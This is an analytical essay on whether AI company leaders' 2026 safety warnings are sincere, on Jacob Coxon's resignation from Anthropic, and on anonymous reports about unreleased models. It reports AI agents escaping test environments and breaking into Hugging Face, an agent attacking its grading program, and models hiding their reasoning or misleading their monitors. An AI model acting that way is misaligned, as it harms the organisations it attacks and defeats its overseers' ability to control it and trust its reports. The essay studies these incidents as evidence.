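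Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI also calculates its perplexity figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Amodei wants the law to decide how fast companies may go, while Altman and Brockman seem to rely on an agreement between companies.

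### Are the warnings advertisements?

Warning that a product might take over the internet also makes it sound very powerful. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical programmer's blog post, lists warnings going back to 2019, when OpenAI called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in full. Every 2026 warning on the list came close to a product launch or a financing event. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay.

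The blogger admits this doesn't prove anybody timed the warnings. Anthropic would find it hard to avoid such coincidences. If a company has one launch or financing event a month, about 69% of the days in the year fall within ten days of one.

In the 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, argued that critics accept companies' exaggerated claims about their products but call the claimed abilities frightening instead of wonderful. He named this "criti-hype". It gets the critics attention and supports the company's claims, while the product's actual but duller problems go unstudied. On this view, a senator who repeats Amodei's botnet forecast in a speech against Anthropic is advertising for the company.

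Vinsel was writing nearly two years before ChatGPT, and his argument applies only when the company's claim is exaggerated. Repeating that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face isn't spreading hype, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and METR examined it from outside. But the botnet forecast rests on Amodei's judgement, so a critic who repeats it as fact is doing what Vinsel describes.

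Anthropic's prospectus, the document it gave to potential investors, is a useful test of the advertising theory, because if talk of catastrophe sold shares, the prospectus should contain a lot of it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing mentioned such risks only briefly and played them down quite a lot. That counts somewhat against the theory, though lawyers would probably have toned down the language anyway.

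The prospectus is also weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe in the danger, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue. However, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) notes that few companies, if any, have warned investors about human extinction. A subtler kind of advertising is easier to find, since Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic presented the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the risks. A company benefits more from a warning if customers and investors conclude that it is more careful than its competitors.

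Public warnings can also hurt a leader's own company. If Claude helps somebody attack a power station, the victims' lawyers can quote Amodei to show that Anthropic knew about the danger. Politicians may want to restrict AI more than he does; Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

### Would the rules hurt Anthropic's rivals more?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain their own regulation and shape it for their benefit. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies this theory of regulatory capture to AI. If a model needs a certificate before release, the leading companies can afford one, and their challengers find it harder to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, but observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race Amodei wants to slow.

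If Amodei wants rules that protect Anthropic, the rules he proposes should burden Anthropic less than its rivals. Some of his proposals fit that theory better than others. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes the waiting period and the export bills he supports, and Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes what Amodei wrote about liability.

| Amodei's proposal | Who would probably bear most of the cost |
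|---|---|
| Compulsory testing and embedded evaluators | Every company near the frontier, but a rich one would notice the cost less |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor | The leading companies, because their rivals could catch up during the wait |
| Companies stay liable for careless harm even if they obey the new rules | Any company whose AI causes harm, including Anthropic |
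| Tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Nvidia, equipment makers and Chinese AI developers |

The export controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so regulatory capture explains them well, though Amodei also has a national-security argument for them. But a company that cared only about staying ahead would hardly ask the government to stop it from using its best model for three months, so regulatory capture is a poor explanation for the waiting period.

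A leaked 37-page draft bill is more damaging to Amodei. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported in October that Anthropic had been promoting the bill in Congress. To halt a model, the government would have had to persuade a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, possibly including parts of California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. Two days after the report, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws, and Amodei now says that states should be free to go further. The draft is probably better evidence of what Anthropic wanted in October than any essay, because Anthropic wrote it for the people who draft laws.

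OpenAI has been less consistent. In May 2023 Altman suggested to the Senate that the government should license powerful models, and a month later Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. Brockman, who signed the November essay, was an early donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI. Both men are free to change their minds, but readers should give more weight to OpenAI's support for a specific bill than to a general call for standards.

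### What they said before they had products

If Amodei and Altman were worried about AI before they had chatbots to sell, they can't have invented the danger to sell them. In February 2015, nearly ten months before he and others founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post he called for governments to regulate it.

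Altman was then running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, so he wasn't a complete outsider, but he had no AI model to sell. That May he emailed Elon Musk that if AI was going to come anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. The email became public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman's fear came before OpenAI, but it also became an argument for starting the company.

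Amodei says he began working on AI's risks "as early as 2016", and links to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper he wrote with Christiano and others while he was at Google, about five years before Anthropic existed. One of the problems it describes is "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score by cheating. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they tried to break into the program grading them. But the paper mostly discusses ordinary accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, and deliberately avoids extreme scenarios. It shows that Amodei worked on safety early, but not that he was warning of a catastrophe then.

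In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha defends Amodei's later calls for regulation by pointing out that he made them while OpenAI was clearly ahead. This is a good reply to the charge that he began supporting regulation only once it suited him, but it doesn't cover his new call to slow down. In the September essay, he says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. That may well be right, but he came to favour slowing down just as his company took the lead.

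### What the companies gave up

Both companies say they have lost money or time by being cautious. An outsider has to ask how much the company lost through each act, whether it would have done the same without believing in the danger, and whether anyone else can confirm the company's account.

| Act in 2026 | Cost to the company | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | None, since it removes a possible cost | The policy before and after |
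| OpenAI holds back its largest training run (August) | A delay of some weeks | OpenAI's announcements, but not its computers |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models (September) | "Real", by its own account, with no figure | Very little |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Lost sales and attention | That customers can't buy it, but not why |
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators (from September) | Less secrecy and some awkward findings | Whatever the evaluators publish |
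| Anthropic delays its next model by at least six weeks (November) | Perhaps half of a three-month lead | Its public statements, but not the training dates |

OpenAI's August pause only delayed the work. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) calls the pause expensive and admirable, but adds that outside testers later said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

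The September pause is only moderate evidence of what Altman believes. OpenAI's agents had caused several incidents by then, and almost any company would have stopped to find out why, if only to reassure customers and politicians. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to confirm and probably cost the company more. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns about the model, and the company said it had to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. But an agent that ignores its instructions is also a defective product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back.

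Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as damage control. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei saying that no particular incident caused it. He says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could matter a lot. But part of the aim was to prevent theft of the model, which Anthropic would want to do anyway.

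Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November or will see the training begin in January, but it also supplies some evidence for the delay. Anthropic had said in its prospectus on 26 October that it was putting off a new model for more than a month. False statements in a prospectus can bring lawsuits, so the delay is probably real, although part of the 30 November announcement was already public.

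Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. The rise is poor evidence that the delay cost nothing, because the shares had fallen the week before and index funds had to buy them that afternoon for unrelated reasons.

The delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR reported in November that the abilities of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks and then resumed at the doubled speed, Anthropic would make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did at the old speed.

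Without the report from METR's embedded evaluators, the public would have only Anthropic's word for the acceleration. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, also objects that METR and Anthropic share investors and staff. An evaluator chosen and paid by the government would be more convincing.

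The most awkward decision for Amodei came in February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, so it could have argued then, as it can now, that stopping alone would only put a more careless company in front.

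Amodei now says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Outsiders could compare the old pledge with what the company did, but the new one depends on what Amodei believes. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI's rules have also, since 2025, let it relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without them.

Anthropic also kept raising money, including $81 billion from the November share sale. This doesn't prove hypocrisy, because it is consistent with Amodei's strategy of a "race to the top", in which Anthropic stays near the front and shows that careful practices can succeed, so that competitors copy them. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators is some evidence that this can work. But Amodei concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field, and it is very convenient for a chief executive to believe that commercial success serves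 safety.

Someone who really fears a catastrophe might still race to build AI if he thinks others will race without him, so continuing to build it doesn't necessarily show that his warnings are insincere. Similarly, a factory owner may support a pollution law but not install expensive filters until his competitors must. We would expect a sincere leader to want rules that bind his own company, to let outsiders check whether it obeys them, and to accept some losses before any law requires them. Anthropic has done some of each, but on a scale that its business could easily absorb.

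### Huang, Zuckerberg and investors

People who call the warnings exaggerated have interests of their own. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use. A slowdown would threaten its sales, and the export controls Amodei supports would take away some of its customers. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) mentions that Huang publicly rebuked Amodei over those controls.

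Huang's best argument, made in Paris in June 2025, was that people who want AI to be safe should develop it in the open, rather than in a dark room while assuring everybody that it is safe. The Hugging Face break-in supports him, because OpenAI's agents had escaped their tests before the public knew anything about them. But openness has its own risk, because a company can't recall a model once anybody can download it, and users can remove its safeguards. Nvidia would profit from more companies building models, but that doesn't affect whether either point is correct.

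Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested in September 2026 that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he cited Meta's delay of its Muse model. The delay is a fair counterexample to the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, but it shows only that one company once held back a dangerous product without a law requiring it. According to KTVU, Muse had hacked another company in August after a mistake in a safety test gave it access to the internet.

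Meta's interest is less obvious than Nvidia's. Compulsory testing would burden a company trying to catch up, but a speed limit on the leaders would help it. The New Indian Express says that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI persuaded Trump in August to drop a proposed self-regulating body for the industry, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories. Within weeks, Elon Musk, who owns SpaceXAI, endorsed Amodei's essay, which names no speed and promises no action, so endorsing it committed him to nothing.

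The investor Sacks objects that Anthropic and OpenAI need nobody's permission to slow down, and that the threat of lawsuits already gives companies a reason to prevent harm. The first point is correct, as Anthropic's six-week delay shows, though a company may do less alone than if its rivals had to match it. The threat of lawsuits works for harm that a company can pay for, but it works poorly for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth or leaves nobody to sue.

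Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, compared the politics of AI to Prohibition in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, using an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. "Baptists" sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, while "bootleggers" wanted the ban because they would profit from selling it illegally. Andreessen cast chief executives who ask for regulation as the bootleggers. The comparison explains how a bad law can attract sincere supporters, but it can't show that a particular law is bad, since a good law would also have some supporters who profit from it.

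Andreessen also argued that AI has no goals and can't want to kill anyone, because it isn't alive. That argument looks weaker after the Hugging Face break-in. Whether or not the agents wanted anything, they attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack.

### Why a motive does not refute an argument

Amodei stands to profit from the claim that AI is dangerous, and Huang from the claim that it isn't. One of these claims must be true, so profiting from a claim doesn't make it false, and motives alone can't settle whether AI is dangerous.

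Having an interest in a claim makes someone's testimony weaker evidence for it. The selective witness in the earlier example raised a reader's estimate from 10% to 25%. An executive who gains from warning about a danger might do so with probability 0.8 if it were real and 0.6 if it weren't, which would raise the estimate to only 13%. Even if he would give the same warning whether or not the danger were real, the estimate would stay at 10% rather than fall.

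These calculations apply when a reader relies on the speaker's word. A reader who can check an argument's premises can ignore who made it. Amodei's claim that the agents attacked targets nobody had given them doesn't depend on his honesty, because METR investigated the attack. His claim that progress has sped up also has some outside support from METR. His forecast of a botnet depends almost entirely on his own judgement, so his interests matter much more there. He named a period for it, March to September 2027, so readers will at least be able to check the forecast later.

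Speakers' interests can still affect what they leave out of an argument. According to The New Indian Express, two chief executives argued that customers would abandon agents that misbehave. That is plausible, but Hugging Face wasn't the customer in this case, so it had no business to take elsewhere. Knowing what a speaker stands to gain helps readers work out where to look for missing facts.

The same caution applies to reassurance from the people who warn. Amodei writes of the risks in his November essay that with the right choices "we can make them very small". Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely. Anthropic can survive if the public thinks AI is dangerous, but staying in business would be much harder if people thought nobody could make AI safe. Amodei therefore has a stronger interest in the reassurance than in the warning, and has given less evidence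 for the reassurance.

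## Jacob Coxon's resignation: checking a departing employee's claims

Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, four days before its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain, had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

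*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the post had more than 150 million views two days later. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, although Leike was more senior. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon benefited from public anger about data centres. He also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a claim seeming more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon is right.

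Two current Anthropic employees quickly backed him: Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, and Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing AI systems. Coxon then gave an interview to Axios (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*) that explained his position better than his post had.

### The thread, claim by claim

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the whole thread. The table lists the thread's claims in order and classifies them as observations, reports of colleagues' beliefs, forecasts or judgements. It leaves out Coxon's appeals to readers and other researchers because they make no claims.

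| What Coxon wrote | Kind of claim | What could check it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has resigned after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic | Observation | Employment records | Anthropic colleagues replied to him by name; he says he spent only four months there |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Judgement | An agreed standard, then internal records | He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety |
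| Both are racing to build self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives | Observation and judgement | Research plans and budgets | Both companies say AI already helps build its successors |
| AI will soon be able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power | Forecast | Later events, if "soon" had a date | Agents have broken into several organisations, which is far short of "anything" |
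| Progress is not slowing | Observation | Repeated tests of new models | METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as a year earlier |
| The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Report of beliefs | An anonymous survey of staff | Hubinger and Marks largely agree |
| This is not a marketing stunt | Judgement about motives | Private messages, and what the companies give up | Disputed |
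| Executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private | Observation | Names, messages or other witnesses | He named nobody; Marks says senior staff worry more |
| No other human activity is this dangerous | Judgement | Comparison with other risks, such as nuclear war | Depends on the forecasts |
| Many people at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake | Report of beliefs | A survey of OpenAI's staff | Its leaders have voiced alarm, but they may not be typical |
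| Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but feel locked in a race | Report of beliefs | A survey of Anthropic's staff | Marks gives a similar explanation |
| No private company should take this gamble, or rush alignment without extraordinary confidence | Judgement | Evidence can settle only whether a company has a plan | Hubinger says Anthropic has none yet for superintelligence |
| The Hugging Face attack has made agreements between American companies more viable | Judgement | Whether they reach one | Amodei and Altman backed the idea within days |
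| The world is not on track to prevent a global race, and doing so may require a temporary ban | Forecast and judgement | Later events | Too early to score |

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". That is too pessimistic about some rows, since a good survey could test every claim about what staff believe. But hardly any row contains an observation that was both new and checkable. The main exception is Coxon's statement that senior people express fears in private that they tone down for the press. If he is right, the companies' leaders are understating their fears, so talk of danger is not just publicity. He could have strengthened the claim without naming anyone by saying how many people he meant and what kind of jobs they held.

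### Was he a whistleblower?

Several journalists complained that Coxon offered no proof. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots or an example of executives ignoring a warning sign. She quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". She also quotes Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon was not blowing the whistle because he had not revealed any non-public information about either company's practices.

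Krietzberg was right about the thread, and Coxon's interview with Axios supports him. Axios called Coxon a "whistleblower" in its headline, but he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared what would happen later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He may have had no incident at Anthropic to document. Any duty of confidentiality would also have limited what he could publish, and outsiders can't tell which of these reasons mattered more.

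His admission makes him a more believable witness, because it weakened his own story in the week when most people were listening. But it also rules out the most natural reading of "Neither company is acting responsibly", that he had watched both of them behave badly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he didn't call either company's safety work fake. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* reports that he considered Anthropic's efforts genuine, but thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. By that standard, Anthropic could pass every safety inspection and still be irresponsible. That is a reasonable opinion to hold, but Coxon's job gives him no special authority on it.

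His first-hand knowledge was also narrower than some coverage implied. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) referred in its headline to what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", although he had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He must have arrived there around May, so he had left OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A pretraining researcher is well placed to see how quickly new models improve, but less well placed to judge how other teams test them before release, unless he worked with those teams.

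### What Hubinger and Marks confirmed

Hubinger replied that Coxon was "correct here" and that people at Anthropic really do believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to do so. HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* includes his follow-up post, in which he called the risk from present models low. He worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and said this was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

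Marks, who stressed that he was not writing on behalf of his employer, said AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years. He said they continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible developers would otherwise get there first. He wrote that existing methods can "nudge" AI towards better behaviour but can't robustly align it. The plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's models. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

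These replies are strong evidence about what insiders believe. Suppose a reader thought it equally likely that such fears were common at Anthropic or that Coxon was exaggerating. The head of alignment science might well agree in public if the fears were common, say with probability 0.3, but would hardly ever do so if they weren't, say with probability 0.02. The likelihood ratio is 15, which raises the reader's estimate that the fears are common from 50% to 94%.

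The same replies are much weaker evidence that the fears are justified, because people who are sincerely afraid will say so whether or not they are right. Suppose the probability that Hubinger would reply as he did is 0.3 if superintelligence will escape human control and 0.2 if it won't. A reader who initially gave loss of control a 10% chance should then raise that to 14%. The two probabilities differ only because of Hubinger's expertise. He has studied the problem closely and might have changed his mind if the danger had turned out to be easy to avoid.

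Hubinger's confirmation also covered a longer period than Coxon's claim. Coxon wrote of "the end of the decade", which is about four years away, while Hubinger wrote of "the next decade". If the risk were the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years would mean about 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger probably doesn't think the risk is constant, but he gave no figure for 2030. Hinton's later 10% was a response to Hubinger's figure, not a second estimate.

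Marks's most interesting claim is that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This may be because people worry more as they learn more about the secret models. It may also be because Anthropic, which has always presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, attracted many early employees who were already worried, and early employees tend to become senior. Surveying employees about how worried they were when they joined could separate these explanations.

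The three people who replied all work on safety, so they don't represent everyone who builds AI. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that most people at the leading companies still expected to steer the technology without great damage to society. Opinions may have changed over the summer, but nobody can measure that from a few posts on X.

Hubinger's remark about having no plan deserves more weight than the probability he gave, because he was describing the state of his own field at his own company. An alignment researcher does gain some importance when people think alignment is hard, but the company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors would much rather have heard that he had the problem under control.

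Some of what Marks wrote can also be checked against known events. He said that AI systems from several developers had hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies without being asked to. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* lists three such incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, and another involving its Mythos 5 model that the UK's AI Security Institute reported. Anthropic said that misconfigured test environments had contributed to the three incidents it disclosed, and that it had deliberately switched off the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards. The break-ins did happen, but some of the test environments were less secure than Marks implied.

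Outsiders can't repeat such checks on every new model. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’* reports that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to security organisations outside the United States, including the UK institute, which had tested OpenAI's Astra before its release.

### The shares he gave up and the shares he kept

Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. The company was then preparing for a stock-market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion, according to Nolan.

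The timing makes this a costly signal, because Coxon could have waited until November, collected his first shares and then published the same thread. Someone who mainly wanted attention would probably have waited. Kokotajlo probably risked more when he refused OpenAI's exit agreement, because his shares had already vested. Nobody has reported what Coxon's first Anthropic shares would have been worth.

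Coxon also kept his shares in OpenAI and has not disclosed their value. They give him conflicting interests. A ban on improving AI would probably make them worth less, so he was speaking against his own interest when he called for one. Damage to Anthropic's reputation might help OpenAI, its main rival. But if he had wanted to promote OpenAI, he would hardly have written that many of its staff had failed to grasp the stakes while Anthropic's understood them well.

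In November Robert Reich, a political scientist at Stanford University, publicly asked Coxon why he had kept his OpenAI shares. "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money," Coxon replied, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He accepted that selling the shares or giving them away might make his case more convincing, but doubted that donating the money would change anything. Zvi recorded that by 19 November Coxon had pledged to donate his equity. Because the pledge followed considerable embarrassment, it is better evidence of how he responds to criticism than of what he believed in September.

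His frankness at Stanford counts slightly in his favour, because someone trying to make a career of warning about AI would have prepared an answer that made him look better. He also said he might go back to an AI company one day. If he can, he gave up less by resigning than someone whom no laboratory would hire again.

He made one new claim at Stanford, that the leading companies want to go as fast as possible and give "lip service" to slowing down so that their employees don't leave in large numbers. He didn't explain how he knew this, and it is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that Anthropic's efforts were genuine. Perhaps he meant that the staff are sincere while the business has other priorities. The sacrifices the companies are willing to make are better evidence of those priorities than his impression.

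### Lambert's and Newport's objections

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks that Coxon acted sincerely but that the fears are exaggerated. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes cyberattacks on infrastructure and biological risks seriously. He says that a substantial group of employees at the leading companies, though perhaps not a majority, share Coxon's views. Lambert's statement is useful corroboration because he thinks those employees are wrong and has no wish to exaggerate their number.

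He explains these beliefs by saying that people at the companies, especially Anthropic, work with "religious energy" among colleagues who find such beliefs normal. This is an impression. He says his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic share it, but their own social circle could influence them too. His technical argument is easier to assess. He expects AI to speed up AI research, but thinks that people will remain a bottleneck in deciding what to build and where to spend resources, and that models superhuman at mathematics and programming will stay weak at intuition and creativity. He admits that many insiders predicted AI's progress better than he did. That is a reason to take their next forecast of capabilities seriously, though their record doesn't cover what happens if AI improves itself without much human help.

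According to Lambert, Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before he posted, and Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon asked AI safety groups to amplify the post, but has no proof, and says nobody expected it to spread so far. A publicity plan helps explain why Coxon reached so many people, but it doesn't make his claims less likely to be true, since someone who believed them would want them heard.

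The computer scientist Cal Newport was angrier. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, an agent that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. He says this becomes hazardous when developers give the agent hacking tools, remove its safeguards and leave it running unsupervised for days, and that companies could stop building such agents with almost no loss of revenue.

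Newport's account fits the summer's break-ins better than it fits Hubinger's warning. Newport guessed that Hubinger had those agents in mind, but Hubinger's follow-up was about future systems that improve themselves. Newport doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, so the two disagree about the forecast as well as the remedy. Newport's claim about revenue also needs evidence, because customers pay for agents that can work for hours without help. His question for the companies is still good, because people who say they are afraid of a system ought to explain why they have to build it.

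### Sharma's letter and the New York hearing

Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, so he was probably better placed than Coxon to describe how the company handled danger. When he resigned in February 2026, he wrote that the "world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises", according to Inshorts' *Anthropic's safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns, warns of 'world in peril'*. He was leaving partly to write poetry. His letter drew about a million views. The quoted lines are hardly evidence about Anthropic, because he could have written them after leaving either a very careful company or a reckless one.

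The New York City Council heard more specific testimony on 5 October, when it was considering 10 bills on AI. Coxon came voluntarily, but the council had subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June over a Pentagon contract. The table draws on Gioino (2026), *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*.

| Witness | First-hand testimony | Forecast or inference |
|---|---|---|
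| Coxon | AI writes most of the code at these companies and people don't check it very carefully; he had been trying to automate his own job | On the current path, humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI |
| Kokotajlo | Little that was recent, since he left OpenAI in 2024 | Companies are bad at noticing misaligned AI, will get worse at it, and may mistake "duct tape" for a solution |
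| Turner | Google signed the Pentagon contract while two executives were still reviewing limits he had proposed | The chance of an AI takeover is "roughly one in three" |

Coxon's remark about code was more useful than anything in his September thread. Anthropic says that Claude writes most of its code. An auditor could find out how carefully people check it by sampling recent changes, seeing who reviewed them and for how long, and counting the faults that got through. If Coxon's remark applied to Anthropic, careless checking sounds very much like the corner-cutting he said in September he hadn't seen there. Somebody should ask him when and at which company he noticed it.

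Turner's account was the easiest to check because there is a document and three named people can contradict him. He said he had sent 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, who passed them to Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter. Google signed before they had finished. Even if they confirm every detail, this would only show how Google handled a military contract and give almost no support to his one-in-three estimate of a takeover.

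Kokotajlo relied on OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face break-in. He pointed out that the agents had "reasonable-looking scores" on tests of alignment and that OpenAI took days to discover what they had done. His argument is strong because these facts don't depend on his word. His years at OpenAI matter more for his claim that it has a "move fast and break things" culture.

Policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also answered questions. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI ignored a subpoena, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, planned to take the company to court. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that none of the staff who answered questions could put a number on the worst-case risk. Refusing to give a number may be more honest than inventing one. But Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, had published an estimate four weeks earlier,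 and the council could usefully have asked Anthropic's representative whether the company thought that estimate was wrong. A spokesperson's failure to give a number is weak evidence either way, since a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to avoid giving a probability of extinction.

### Two dozen unnamed sources

On 24 November Axios published a more alarming report, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had become difficult, or at times impossible, to control in internal tests. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that some models had hidden how they reached their answers, or produced misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, some sources thought the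 problems could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

If the description is accurate, this is the kind of observation Coxon's thread lacked. The public may have heard it only because the source was anonymous. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers weeks earlier, and the law would have given little protection to an employee who went to a newspaper. Anonymity also lets people who don't want attention speak, which removes one motive for exaggerating.

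Because of this protection, readers can't check Axios's sources in most of the ways they can check Coxon. They know how long he worked at Anthropic, what he did there, which shares he kept and how his story has changed, but they know none of this about the sources. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes the sources as "familiar with internal discussions", which could mean that they ran the tests or that they heard about them secondhand. Inshe TV's Ukrainian translation of the report mentions sources both inside and outside the companies.

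The number of sources is impressive only if they saw different things. Suppose one person's report has a likelihood ratio of 3. Twenty-four independent reports would multiply the odds by about 280 billion. If all 24 people had heard about the same test from the same colleague, the combined ratio would still be 3. The actual ratio is somewhere in between, and Axios can judge where much better than its readers can. Axios wrote in September that it had been talking to "dozens of people" inside the companies for months, so the November sources may include some of the same people.

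Anonymity matters less when a source makes an argument than when they report something they saw. One researcher told Axios that if companies keep making models smarter, the models will eventually be able to deceive the people checking them. Readers can assess that reasoning without knowing who offered it. But the value of a statement that a model was impossible to control in a test depends entirely on what the speaker saw and what they meant by "control".

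Neither company's reported reply denied the central claim. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage. A company that could easily disprove the story would probably have said it was false, so the lack of a denial is weak evidence that the story is true. Anthropic's remark about internal models is also plainly true, since unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

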